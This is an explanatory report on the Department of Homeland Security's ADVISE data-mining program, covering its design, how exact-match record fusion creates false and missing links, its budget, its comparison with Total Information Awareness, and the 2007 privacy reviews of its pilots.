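# ADVISE: The Department of Homeland Security's Data-Mining Program, 2003 to 2007

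## What was ADVISE, and how was it meant to work?

ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement) was a research program of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It built software for linking records from many databases into one searchable graph of people, organizations and events. The department suspended testing in March 2007 after questions arose about privacy. That September, a spokesman said the department was dropping the program, which had cost $42 million (Associated Press, *DHS Kills Off Data-Mining Program*, 2007).

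ADVISE was a tool for data mining, which means searching large bodies of data for patterns or relationships that are not obvious in single records. Credit-card companies use data mining to catch fraud, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, used it to find abuse of relief payments after Hurricane Katrina. GAO's *Data Mining* (2007), an audit of ADVISE, describes two common types of search, both of which ADVISE offered. A subject-based search starts from an identifier, such as the name or Social Security number of someone already of interest, and gathers everything the databases hold about that person. A pattern-based search starts from a description and goes through everyone's records to find the people who fit it or depart from it, such as those whose insurance claims look unusual.

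Much of the later argument concerned personally identifiable information, which the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007) defines as information from which someone can infer a person's identity, directly or indirectly, whatever that person's citizenship. Indirect identification matters a good deal here because the program's purpose was to link data. *Data Sciences Technology for Homeland Security Information Management and Knowledge Discovery* (Kolda, Brown and colleagues, 2005) reports on a workshop the department sponsored in September 2004, where the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that date of birth, gender and five-digit zip code together single out 87.1 percent of the US population. Someone can therefore identify most of the people in a file that has these details but no names by joining it to a file that has both.

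### Origin and budget

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007), an audit that Congress ordered, dates the program's start to early 2003, when the department was new. Officials of its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, talked with staff of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, about a data-mining and display tool for DHS intelligence analysts. The laboratories had already built such technology for another federal intelligence agency, and the directorate paid them to develop it further. In 2004 the directorate expanded the plan so that ADVISE would be a general framework that many parts of DHS could adapt to their own analysis.

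The laboratories used spiral development, which Kolda and colleagues describe as deploying a system while still developing it. The budget in the DHS Office of Inspector General's audit accordingly includes money for deployments from the first year on.

| Fiscal year | Development ($ million) | Pilot deployments ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 11.5 |
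| 2005 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| 2006 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 2007 | 1.0 | none | 2.5 |

The totals for 2005 and 2006 include small sums for research, and the 2007 total includes $1.5 million for an operational prototype. The program's budget totaled $42 million. The amount spent on deployments is less certain. The budget lines for deployments add up to about $16.7 million, but department officials told GAO they had spent $12.15 million of roughly $40 million on pilots and test implementations.

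In February 2006 The Christian Science Monitor's *US plans massive data sweep* brought ADVISE to public notice and mentioned "nearly $50 million" in federal funding for that year. That money was for the whole research portfolio to which ADVISE belonged, called Threat and Vulnerability, Testing and Assessment. ADVISE's own budget for fiscal 2006 was $8.5 million, about a sixth as much. Slides that the DHS Privacy Office (2007) released under the Freedom of Information Act show that the portfolio also covered simulations of disease outbreaks, studies of terrorists' motives, and a scheme for governments to exchange passport data before travelers landed.

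### Three layers

People used the name ADVISE for both the toolset, which held no data, and a deployment, which was an installation of the tools loaded with data for a particular use or test. The DHS Privacy Office distinguished between the two. Jay Cohen, the department's under secretary for science and technology, called the toolset "little more than an empty framework to which data must be applied" in a letter quoted in *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system* (The Christian Science Monitor, August 2007). Program officials told GAO that a full implementation would take 12 to 18 months, from installing the hardware through loading and checking the data to training the analysts and handing the system over.

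Data entered ADVISE through its bottom layer, which the designers called the Information Layer. Before anyone could load a source, someone had to fit it to an ontology, which is a fixed list of the kinds of things the graph may contain, the attributes they may have, and the relations that may hold between them. Kolda and colleagues give the example of a database of scientific papers, in which an "authored" relation may run only from an author to a paper. An ontology for counterterrorism would include people, places and meetings, and an "attended" relation that runs from a person to a meeting.

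For structured data, such as a watch list, this mostly means deciding what each column represents. Free text is much harder, because software has to find the names in a sentence and work out how they relate. At the 2004 workshop, Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts put the accuracy of the best tools of the day at 80 to 95 percent for recognizing a person, place or organization, and at 60 to 80 percent for extracting a simple relation between two of them. Those figures describe the field, not ADVISE in particular. If 80 percent of extracted relations are right and the errors are independent, a chain of two relations is right 64 percent of the time, and a chain of three about half the time. For critical documents, the ADVISE developers still relied on people to mark up the text by hand.

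Each item also carried metadata, including the period it covered, whether it concerned a US person, and a confidence score. The score, which ran from 1 to -1, was a subjective judgment of how accurate the data were. Every source had a preset score, but analysts could change the score of a particular item, and the system recorded who made the change.

The Knowledge Layer held the semantic graph, a network in which points (nodes) stand for people, places or events and labelled lines stand for the relationships between them. ADVISE stored these connections in advance, whereas an ordinary database keeps its tables separate and works out a connection when a user asks for one. A user could therefore find out how two people were related by following the lines. A step called fusion joined one source to another. According to the DHS Privacy Office, the software fused all loaded data by exact match,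 so when the same item appeared in two records, it created a common node for both occurrences, with links back to the original documents.

Analysts worked in the Application Layer. They could search for everything connected with one person, or for everyone who had traveled to a certain place in a certain period, and the system returned the results as part of the graph. Selecting a node showed its source and confidence score. The developers also wanted a search for all the short paths between two people, because the single shortest path can be misleading. Two people who share an acquaintance look close but may have no other connection.

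An analyst could also save a pattern as a standing search, and ADVISE would send an alert whenever new data matched all or part of it. GAO's example is a search for everyone traveling from the United States to the Middle East in the next six months. Nearly all of them would be ordinary travelers, so the value of an alert depended heavily on how narrowly the pattern was defined. The department stressed that ADVISE only pointed analysts to relationships and made no decisions about individuals, and GAO agreed.

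Accounts differ on how data would reach ADVISE. The DHS Privacy Office described the system as a way of analyzing information the government had already collected, and said that a human operator had to load all of it. In slides released by the Privacy Office, the department called ADVISE an architecture for "collecting, analyzing, and synthesizing" threat information. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that the deployment for the department's intelligence analysts needed direct connections to the source databases, with data flowing in routinely and automatically. The department probably intended to use automatic feeds but loaded the data by hand in practice.

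### What exact matching gets right and wrong

A figure in the DHS Office of Inspector General's audit shows the idea in miniature. Dick attended a meeting, Jane attended the same meeting, and the information comes from three data sources. Some made-up records fill it in:

| Source | Record |
|---|---|
| Sign-in sheet | Dick Hale attended the Harbor Street meeting of May 4 |
| Informant's report | Jane Moss attended the Harbor Street meeting of May 4 |
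| Student visa file | Jane Moss studies at Lakeside College |

The meeting has the same label in the sign-in sheet and the informant's report, so the software creates one node for it. Jane Moss's name is the same in the informant's report and the visa file, so she also becomes one node. The graph now links Dick Hale to the meeting, the meeting to Jane Moss, and Jane Moss to Lakeside College, a chain that no single source contains. A search on Dick Hale now leads to a foreign student, and an alert for visa holders who have met him would go off as soon as someone loaded the third record.

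But if the woman at the meeting and the woman at the college are different people with the same name, the software still makes one node for both and links the student to a meeting she never attended. Joining the records by name causes this error, even though every record in the table is accurate.

Or suppose there is only one Jane Moss, but the informant spelled her name "Mosse". The graph then has two nodes for her with no line between them, and the search on Dick Hale ends at "Mosse", about whom the system holds nothing else. The analyst never sees the true link, even though the data contains it. This error is harder to catch than the false link because a missing line looks the same as no relationship.

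Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the software required birth dates to match as well as names, it would keep the two women apart, but it would also treat one woman as two people whenever a clerk swapped the day and the month. A looser rule would catch "Mosse" but also merge more strangers. Telling such cases apart is called disambiguation, and software for it already existed in other applications. GAO's auditors, who worked from June to December 2006, found that ADVISE could not distinguish among people with similar identifying information.

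The confidence scores did not solve this problem because they applied to individual pieces of data, and GAO found no mechanism for judging the relationships that the tool uncovered. In the example, the informant's report and the visa file could both have a perfect score of 1 even though the link between them was false. The developers had seen the need to score relationships too. In the 2004 design that Kolda and colleagues describe, confidences attach to the lines of the graph as well as to its nodes. Two years later, either nobody had built a way to assess the lines or that feature had been dropped from the design.

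ADVISE also had no means of anonymizing data, and GAO reported that the department had no plans to add one. Anonymization had come up at the workshop too, where one proposal was a reversible form in which an analyst sees what a person has done but learns who it is only if the information fits a profile of suspicious behavior. ADVISE did have passwords, checks of each request against the user's clearance, and a log of every query and response. These security controls help keep out unauthorized users, but they don't protect the student whom an authorized analyst wrongly connects to a meeting.

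In the program's defense, the tool was unfinished, and every node could be traced to its source documents. A careful analyst who opened the informant's report and the visa file might well notice that the two women differed in age. Such checks can catch false links but not hidden ones, and doing them by hand becomes less realistic as the graph grows.

### How large it was supposed to be

The developers planned for a very large graph, but the published figures for ADVISE are rough and inconsistent. The most quoted figure, 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) entities, comes from a workshop report by Kolda and colleagues, who wrote that "some estimates" put the number of entities the department would have to process that high. The Christian Science Monitor presented it as the number ADVISE would have to store. Elsewhere, the workshop report describes the department's graphs as having "billions of nodes and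 links", which is smaller by a factor of up to a million. By August 2007, the Monitor was reporting trillions of pieces of data.

The loading rates have a similar history. Stephen Dennis, of the department's Information Sharing and Collaboration office, told the workshop that the office expected to process one billion structured and one million unstructured messages an hour. The Associated Press later gave these as rates that ADVISE "was to be capable of". There is some basis for that, since the laboratories were developing ADVISE in response to the office's needs. But Dennis was describing the office's expected load across a whole system of systems, of which ADVISE was only one part.

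The figure of a quadrillion entities was an estimate and the hourly rates were expectations, not measurements of ADVISE. The figures also don't work together as a specification. At a billion items an hour, with one new entity per item, a quadrillion entities would take a million hours to load, or about 114 years. At only 100 bytes each, they would fill 100 petabytes, but the system that the DHS Office of Inspector General described ran on ten to fifteen servers.

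A center at Johns Hopkins University tested the tools on made-up records. According to the DHS Privacy Office, by July 2007 it had confirmed that the software could perform its basic functions of bringing several sources into one framework, searching them and displaying the results, and preliminary tests showed that it fused data correctly. The department put the evaluation on hold before the capacity tests were complete.

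Meanwhile the directorate had put ADVISE to work on real records. The DHS Office of Inspector General examined three pilots, all of them running by January 2005:

- The Biodefense Knowledge Management System, at Lawrence Livermore, looked for links in information about biological threats.
- All Weapons of Mass Effect, also at Livermore, assessed the ability of foreign and domestic terrorist groups to develop and use such weapons.
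- The Threat-Vulnerability Integration System (TVIS), the main showcase for ADVISE, served the department's own intelligence analysts.

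## Was ADVISE a successor to Total Information Awareness?

Few people outside the government knew about ADVISE until a newspaper reported on it in February 2006. Critics compared it to Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program on finding terrorists through large-scale data analysis. Congress had ended TIA in 2003 after an outcry over privacy. The comparison also raised a legal question, because Congress had forbidden every federal department to fund a "successor program".

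### What TIA was and how it ended

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs research for the Pentagon, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. DARPA hired John Poindexter, a retired vice admiral and President Reagan's former national security adviser, to lead it. Most of the office's projects developed single tools, and Total Information Awareness (TIA) was meant to combine them into a working prototype. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists a planned budget of $53.8 million for TIA for fiscal 2003 through 2005, with separate budgets for the projects that supplied the tools.

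Two of those projects had aims similar to ADVISE's. Genisys was meant to let an analyst search many databases without knowing where the information was stored or how each database was organized. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was meant to find relationships among people, organizations and places in free text, and then recognize patterns in those relationships that pointed to an attack.

DARPA told Congress that under Total Information Awareness, a "red team" of experts would imagine an attack and work out what its planners would have to do beforehand, such as fly to the target to scout it or buy materials for a bomb. These steps leave transaction records, and analysts would search databases for the resulting pattern. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that private companies held most of these databases,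 which might have covered the everyday lives of most Americans. The government would have needed access to almost everyone's records to find a few suspects. DARPA said it used only lawfully obtained intelligence and synthetic data in its tests.

According to The IT Law Wiki, Congress barred domestic deployment of TIA early in 2003 but let the research continue. Congress also demanded a report, which DARPA delivered that May. By then DARPA had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old name had led some people to think the Pentagon wanted dossiers on US citizens.

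Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness in September 2003. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a leading opponent, said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that the discovery of a planned website for betting on terrorist strikes had given him another reason to push for ending the program. According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), House and Senate negotiators ordered the Information Awareness Office closed immediately and let DARPA keep only four of the office's research projects.

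The ban became law on September 30 in the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It covered TIA under both names, the components DARPA had developed for it, and any successor funded by DARPA "or any other Department or element of the Federal Government". It exempted certain analysis tools described in a classified annex, but agencies could deploy these only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence work conducted overseas or against non-citizens.

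The Christian Science Monitor wrongly reported, in a timeline accompanying its 2006 article, that Congress terminated TIA and then shut down "its successor, Terrorism Information Awareness". These were two names for one program, which Congress ended once. The newspaper may have mistaken the earlier limit on deployment for a first termination.

### How the comparison arose

The Monitor's article of February 9, 2006 quoted Lee Tien, a staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, who wrote that ADVISE "looks very much like TIA", with "the same emphasis on broad collection and pattern analysis". Others soon took up the comparison. Mother Jones' *TIA Is Back* (2006) was more cautious than its title suggests, and acknowledged that such a system might help to foil a plot. The Center for Effective Government's *Dep't of Homeland Security Plans Broad Info Grab*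 (2006) described a close resemblance, but wrongly gave the whole research portfolio's $50 million as ADVISE's own budget.

The comparison returned a year later, when GAO was about to publish its audit. A Washington Post report of February 28, 2007, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *Upcoming GAO Report Details Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)*, described a program that would comb through data on average Americans "such as flight and hotel reservations". The report called ADVISE similar to the Pentagon program, but Free Government Information titled its blog post quoting the report *TIA becomes ADVISE*. On March 8, thirteen months after the earlier comparison, The Washington Times (2007) went beyond resemblance and wrote that ADVISE used "the same data-mining process" that TIA had developed.

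Those who replied mostly did not address whether ADVISE resembled Total Information Awareness. Peter Sand, the department's director of privacy technology, told the Monitor that "before a system leaves the department there's been a privacy review". He also said he did not know the program's current status. By then, the pilots were already using real records. Jeffrey Ullman, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, defended this kind of technology in general. He said it would be "no big deal" if a computer merely suggested that an analyst take a look at him.

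Ullman's argument applies equally to TIA, so it challenges the idea that resembling TIA discredits ADVISE, but not Tien's comparison itself. The argument also depends on how many innocent people the analysts would have to look at. In 2003 DARPA told Congress that it was just beginning to test whether TIA could find rare evidence of terrorism with a manageable number of errors, and had no results yet.

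Under Secretary Jay Cohen made the sharpest objection in 2007, when he complained that the inspector general's audit implicitly compared ADVISE with TIA. The DHS Office of Inspector General answered that it had mentioned TIA only as background, to illustrate the difficulty of balancing privacy with data mining. Both were partly right. The audit does not compare the two programs' technology or data, but it does at least compare their political prospects, since it recalls that Congress shut TIA down over privacy and later warns that neglected privacy concerns posed "similar challenges" for ADVISE.

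People who argued over whether ADVISE was a successor to Total Information Awareness (TIA) often meant different things by "successor". The word could mean that ADVISE inherited TIA's money, staff or code, that it had a similar design without inheriting anything, or that it carried over TIA's approach to protecting privacy.

### Money, staff and code

ADVISE began in early 2003, when TIA was still funded, so it cannot have started as a replacement for a cancelled program. The national laboratories built it from their earlier work for another intelligence agency. Records released to EFF by Rosen (2008), a lawyer for the department, show that Livermore's project on weapons of mass effect, which later tried out ADVISE, started in October 2002 with software written by scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos.

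ADVISE could still have inherited something from TIA later. Its budget more than doubled in fiscal 2004, which began the day after the ban on TIA became law. One likely reason is the directorate's decision in 2004 to widen the program's purpose. Determining whether TIA also contributed requires tracing what happened to TIA's components.

National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), by the reporter Shane Harris, traced two of the most important TIA projects to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a group at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters that developed technology mainly for the NSA. Harris quoted an e-mail in which an executive of the prototype's main contractor told subcontractors about a new sponsor and the project's new name. He also found government documents that described the renamed projects in almost the same words as the originals.

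| Project of the Information Awareness Office | Purpose | After September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype system | Joining the other tools together | Moved to ARDA as "Basketball", with funding until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Helping analysts and officials anticipate attacks | Moved to ARDA as "Topsail"; close to cancellation for lack of funds by February 2006 |
| Four projects on disease outbreaks, war games, and speech and text | Various | Congress let DARPA continue them |
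| Genisys; Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Searching databases; finding links and patterns | Neither on Congress's list nor traced by National Journal |

None of these known destinations is the Department of Homeland Security, which the National Journal article does not mention. The National Research Council also wrote that much of TIA's research had moved to a group serving the NSA, but it relied on the same article, so its account is not independent evidence.

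This evidence has two gaps. The fate of the projects most like ADVISE is unclear, and the inspector general did not name the intelligence agency for which the laboratories had worked. In 2003 the NSA and the CIA were both testing TIA's tools, so ideas or even code could have reached ADVISE indirectly. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside* replays an exchange from a February 2006 Senate hearing in which Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know, and General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, asked to answer in closed session.

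That makes a hidden connection possible but is not evidence of one. As far as is known, ADVISE did not descend from TIA, and neither program's documented history supports the Washington Times's claim about a shared process.

The legal ban would have applied to ADVISE if it had contained components that DARPA developed for TIA. Resembling TIA was probably not enough. In 2004 GAO counted at least 14 federal data-mining efforts aimed at terrorism, and a ban on everything that resembled TIA could have covered many of them. Congress also seems not to have read the ban that broadly, since in 2006 it responded to concerns about ADVISE by ordering audits.

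### Design

The case for calling ADVISE a successor is much stronger on design. Both programs were meant to combine many databases, find links among people, organizations and events, and alert an analyst when new data matched even part of a pattern.

The two programs also divided the work in the same way. DARPA supplied software and training, while the agencies testing TIA used data they already held. With ADVISE, the office that installed the tools chose the data. The department insisted that ADVISE was a technology and "NOT a database", but that does not distinguish it from TIA, because DARPA could have described TIA's tools in much the same terms.

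Another defense was that people, not the software, decided what to look for. In March 2007 Sand asked Herbert Engle, who was answering questions about the tests of ADVISE, whether it could find new patterns by itself. Engle replied that it could not, and that an analyst had to identify them. Sand took this to mean that analysts also had to create the links, but Engle explained that the links came from the loaded data and an analyst asked to see them.

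Engle's answer rules out software that would decide by itself what a terrorist looks like. But TIA's basic method also started with patterns written by people, in this case its red team. The difference is that DARPA was also paying for software that would learn patterns from examples, which it planned to have ready in early 2005. ADVISE could not do this in 2007, although one of the department's descriptions of the research lists "pattern discovery" among its aims.

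The two programs differed most in the data they used, at least in practice. Poindexter had called transactions a significant new source of data for finding terrorists. The ADVISE data listed in Rosen's release are mainly government records. The data listed for TVIS, the pilot for the department's intelligence analysts, include the no-fly list, daily summaries from the Terrorist Screening Center, records of foreign graduate students, and about 200 intelligence messages entered by hand. A separate deployment that looked for unusual cargo used PIERS, a commercial database of shipping records. None of the lists includes hotel bookings or credit-card purchases.

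However, this narrow range was largely because data was hard to get. The laboratories had identified about 50 possible sources for TVIS inside the department and 100 outside it, but by March 2007 the pilot had received only seven small data sets. Engle himself gave flight information and phone records as an example of what ADVISE could combine.

The plans for ADVISE and TIA were very similar, and Tien's remark was reasonable, though DARPA's plans depended more on private transactions and on software that learns. Comparing ADVISE as it ran with TIA as DARPA imagined it would be unfair, since TIA's own tests also used data the government already had.

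### Safeguards

TIA included a privacy research project, Genisys Privacy Protection, for which DARPA budgeted $13.8 million over fiscal 2003 to 2005. Of that, $3.9 million was for the first year, when the entire ADVISE budget was $5.0 million. Related work at the PARC research center concerned a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and a private database. It would release identifying details only to authorized users, block queries that could expose an ordinary citizen's identity, and keep a log that nobody could alter. Someone outside the government would operate these controls.

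Latanya Sweeney, one of the speakers at the 2004 workshop, told the Monitor in 2006, "At this point, ADVISE has no funding for privacy technology." She based this on a request for research proposals that the Office of Naval Research had issued on the department's behalf. The request did not name ADVISE, but the technology it described closely matched ADVISE documents. Neither this request nor any other she had seen offered money for provable privacy technology.

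That evidence is indirect, and Sweeney may not have seen all of the program's spending, but later records support her. The inspector general's budget table has no line for privacy research, although the development money could have paid for some. The tool still could not anonymize data when GAO examined it. The department's description of ADVISE says that its privacy technology was based on what intelligence agencies already used. The Center for Effective Government had reported that reversible anonymization was planned, but it was only a proposal from the workshop.

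ADVISE had working access controls and audit logs, which DARPA was still researching for TIA. But it had no way to hide people's identities from the analysts who were allowed to use it, a protection that TIA's plans included.

But those plans were unproven. DARPA expected its first privacy algorithms in the quarter when Congress ended the program. The National Research Council warned that protecting each database separately does not protect the people in a merged one, and that no confidentiality tool helps once an authorized user asks for exactly linked files. A finished privacy appliance might therefore have done little for a student whom an analyst had wrongly linked to a meeting. PARC's work on the appliance stopped when Congress cut TIA's funding, but the prototype system and Genoa II continued at ARDA.

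## What did the privacy reviews find?

ADVISE had to follow the ordinary privacy rules for federal computer systems. In 2007 three government offices reviewed whether the Department of Homeland Security had followed those rules. They agreed that the department had not assessed the privacy risks when it should have, but disagreed about what the rules required and about some of the facts.

### The legal tests

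A privacy impact assessment is a study of how a federal system handles personal information and what risks result. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one before an agency develops or buys technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form. The department's guidance, first issued in 2004, requires the assessment before a pilot test begins. Program managers fill in a short form, called a privacy threshold analysis, to find out whether their program needs an assessment. A program that uses no personally identifiable information does not need one.

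The system of records notice comes from an older law, the Privacy Act of 1974. An agency must publish one when it keeps records about people that it retrieves by name or another personal identifier. The notice describes what the records contain, how people can see and correct them, and the "routine uses" for which the agency may disclose them, which must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, known as US persons, whereas the department requires impact assessments for information about anyone.

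A search can therefore trigger one requirement but not the other. Suppose an analyst asks for every foreign student who has more than one driver's license. The system needs an impact assessment because the search returns a list of identifiable people. But the results are not a system of records and need no notice of their own, because the analyst did not search by anyone's name.

### Three reviews with different limits

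GAO conducted the first review at the request of the House Appropriations Committee. It dated its report February 28, 2007, and released it on March 21. GAO mostly evaluated the tool itself and the plans for using it. It did not examine intelligence uses of ADVISE, including those at the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, so it left out TVIS, the main pilot.

Congress ordered the second review in the conference report on the department's 2007 budget. The DHS Office of Inspector General conducted it from October 2006 to March 2007 and limited its privacy review to what GAO had not covered, particularly the intelligence office. Its auditors visited the Livermore and Pacific Northwest laboratories, where they watched ADVISE run on real data. The report is dated June 2007 but became public only on August 13, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

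The DHS Privacy Office began the third review under its own legal powers, after conversations with the Science and Technology Directorate suggested that deployments were using personal information without the required paperwork. Its report of July 11, 2007, is the only one with a separate finding for each deployment, but the office depended heavily on what the directorate told it. A list of open questions from March 2007, which Rosen released, shows that the office still did not know whether anyone had loaded data into the weapons pilot.

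### The rulings on each deployment

| Deployment | Data, according to the Privacy Office | Impact assessment | Privacy Act notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins tests | Synthetic data only | Not needed | Not at issue |
| All Weapons of Mass Effect | Classified messages about foreign groups and a few individuals | Needed, but missing | Act did not apply, because the messages left out US persons |
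| Biodefense | None yet in ADVISE | To be settled before any use | To be settled before any use |
| Cargo trial | 3,636,901 shipping records, plus census trade data | Impossible to determine | Existing notice was enough |
| Immigration demonstration | Samples from up to eight sources, including student visas, visa overstays, the no-fly list and law-enforcement records | Needed, but missing | Existing notices were enough |
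| TVIS | No-fly and extra-screening lists, reports of border encounters, student visa records, intelligence reports | Needed, but missing | Existing notices were enough |

In the cargo trial, one scenario looked for products that might carry avian flu. Another looked for goods that violated intellectual property rights, and it displayed the names of the shipper and other parties, which can be either companies or people. The directorate deleted the data and erased the hard drives when the trial ended in September 2006, so nobody could check whether the names had belonged to companies or people.

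The immigration demonstration took place on July 28, 2005, and showed foreign students who were associated with several driver's licenses. Two years later, neither the directorate nor the immigration agency could say which of the eight sources they had loaded. In its March questions, the Privacy Office wrote that it was impossible to determine whether there had been a privacy violation without this information, but by July it had ruled anyway. The ruling holds up because the office found personal information in all eight sources and an existing notice for each, so the answer is the same whichever sources the directorate used.

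The finding on notices is less convincing for TVIS. The notice for the no-fly list allowed disclosure for testing systems that support traveler screening. The Privacy Office decided that TVIS qualified because it was developing technology for "screening and intelligence purposes". But TVIS served intelligence analysts, and according to a summary in Rosen's release, the directorate loaded the list mainly to demonstrate data fusion. A stricter reviewer might have found that this use exceeded what the notice allowed.

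Meeting the notice rule also did little to inform the public about ADVISE. The notices described the source databases, but people would have needed a published impact assessment to learn that the department was combining them.

### How late the assessments were

The inspector general set the dates on which the three pilots began against the dates on which the directorate submitted the privacy documents:

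| Pilot | Running from | Threshold analysis | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense | October 2004 | November 6, 2006 | March 7, 2007 |
| All Weapons of Mass Effect | December 2004 | July 21, 2006 | January 19, 2007 |
| TVIS | January 2005 | June 27, 2006 | January 19, 2007 |

Going by these dates, every pilot ran for at least 17 months before the directorate submitted even the short form, and for at least two years before it submitted an assessment. Submitted documents also needed approval, and in July 2007 the Privacy Office was still reviewing a draft for the next version of TVIS.

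The date for the weapons pilot is open to dispute. The Privacy Office wrote that the pilot first used the laboratories' older software and that the directorate did not test ADVISE on the pilot's data until 2006. That would make the delay much shorter, but the tests would still have come before the assessment.

According to the inspector general, the delay came from misunderstandings on both sides. The program's managers believed the offices that owned the data were responsible for the privacy documents. The Privacy Office had opened in 2003 with a chief and one assistant, and concentrated on projects with a formal business case, which ADVISE lacked. The office had also told the directorate that the tool needed no assessment because it contained no personal data.

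The office took the same position in its first report to Congress on data mining. The DHS Privacy Office's *Data Mining Report* (2006), dated July 6, mentions ADVISE only in a footnote. There the office explained that it left out tools like ADVISE because the tools themselves did not mine data, although a particular implementation might. By then the pilots had been running for at least about 18 months.

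The inspector general wrote that the Privacy Office did not know about the live data. Yet the directorate had submitted the threshold analysis for TVIS nine days before the date of that report. The form described TVIS as a new development effort, which may be why the office did not realize the pilot was already well under way. One of the directorate's descriptions of ADVISE claimed that the Privacy Office had been engaged "since program conception".

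The Privacy Office had therefore played a part in the failure it was reviewing in July 2007, and its review does not mention its earlier advice. That advice, however, covered only the tool without any data in it. According to GAO, the office had reasoned that systems built with the tool would probably need privacy assessments once they began to use personal data. The directorate could not reasonably have taken this as permission to load real records without an assessment.

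The DHS Privacy Office also changed its approach in its second report to Congress, the *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007), which was issued five days before the ADVISE review and included the pilots. Congress had supplied a new definition of data mining, and whether ADVISE met it depended on the data loaded. The office acknowledged that a few of the department's data-mining activities "may have progressed without adequate attention to privacy documentation".

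### Does an empty tool need an assessment?

GAO concluded that ADVISE needed a privacy assessment. The law requires one before an agency develops technology that will handle personal information, and the department clearly intended ADVISE to do so. Under White House guidance, developers should consider the nature, source and uses of the information as far as they know them at the start. Some risks were already foreseeable from the design, such as confusing people with similar names or using data for something other than its original purpose.

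GAO also argued for building safeguards into the tool during development, so that every deployment would have them. Otherwise, each office might have to add its own later, at greater cost. GAO suggested, for example, software that would make an analyst state the purpose of a search and check it against the purposes for which the government had collected the data.

The department replied in February 2007 that an assessment form suits a working system with definite data and uses, not an open-ended set of tools. It proposed a "Privacy Technology Implementation Guide" instead, which would advise developers on protecting privacy at each layer of ADVISE, and asked GAO to change its recommendation. GAO called the guide a positive step but left its recommendation unchanged, because it was unclear whether the tool itself would include any safeguards.

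The Privacy Office defended the guide again in July, arguing that a single assessment could not cover all the ways people might use ADVISE. But it largely agreed with GAO on the substance, because it also wanted technical safeguards built into the tool. They differed mainly on whether the department would have to produce a formal assessment or could rely on guidance.

The finished guide supports GAO's position. The DHS Privacy Office published its *Privacy Technology Implementation Guide* on August 16, 2007. The guide is explicitly "not prescriptive", and it does not address research projects such as ADVISE, even though the department had offered it in place of an assessment. The office and the directorate were discussing a separate guide for research projects. GAO at first closed its recommendation on privacy controls as "not implemented". On its current page, GAO lists both recommendations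 as implemented, citing the new guide and the end of the program, although the department never assessed the tool.

The inspector general took a narrower view than GAO and called for an assessment of each pilot. Under Secretary Jay Cohen objected that privacy law and the department's guidance did not apply to ADVISE because it was a set of tools, not a system. The inspector general answered that the recommendation concerned the pilots, which had used personally identifiable information. Cohen's argument has some merit for tools that hold no data, but it does not explain why the directorate loaded real records without an assessment.

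Cohen also denied that the program had violated any privacy laws. He may have been partly right. The Privacy Office noted in its second report to Congress that the E-Government Act does not require assessments for national security systems, and that the department requires them only as a matter of policy. That exception might cover the weapons pilot and TVIS, but it is harder to apply to the immigration demonstration, which was meant to help an enforcement agency use its own data. None of the three offices explored the exception in their reviews of ADVISE. A spokesman for Cohen's directorate was less defensive, telling the Monitor that ADVISE "was maybe too zealous in its testing".

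### Did the biodefense pilot use ADVISE?

The Privacy Office wrote that the biodefense center at Livermore planned three systems, and that only the last, then on hold, would use ADVISE. The office relied on the directorate for this information. The inspector general, however, described a pilot that had used ADVISE since 2004, and rejected Cohen's request to change the pilot's name in the report. Auditors had seen a demonstration of the pilot at the center that included personally identifiable information. They also cited an April 2006 department briefing to congressional staff that showed the pilot operating from 2004.

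E-mails in Rosen's release support the inspector general. In November 2006, Peter Sand of the Privacy Office told the center to remove personal information from its pilot until the assessment was complete, and suggested using made-up names instead. Tom Bates of the center replied that the names were those of authors of published scientific papers, usually just an initial and a surname, and that the system would be "completely useless" without them. He also asked whether any of "the other ADVISE-related tools/systems" had completed an assessment, which implies that his own system was ADVISE-related.

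The pilot therefore probably used ADVISE, and it certainly held personal information under the department's definition, which includes published names. But that information was much less sensitive than some critics feared. Lee Tien of EFF told the Monitor that the pilot presumably involved people's medical conditions and emergency-room reports, whereas the released e-mails mention only scientific authors.

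### Did anyone use the results?

The Privacy Office told Congress that no pilot involved operational decisions, and Cohen said that the pilots had used the data only briefly and never for decision-making. The inspector general disagreed, finding that the data had been in the pilots for one to two years and that someone had used it at least once to produce classified intelligence. Analysts on the weapons pilot had also found previously unknown connections between organized crime and terrorism.

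According to an undated question-and-answer paper in Rosen's release, discoveries from the deployments on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats were "providing the basis for reports to agencies that expect to initiate actions". The department may have exaggerated, since the paper was meant to show that ADVISE was effective, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pilots were only tests.

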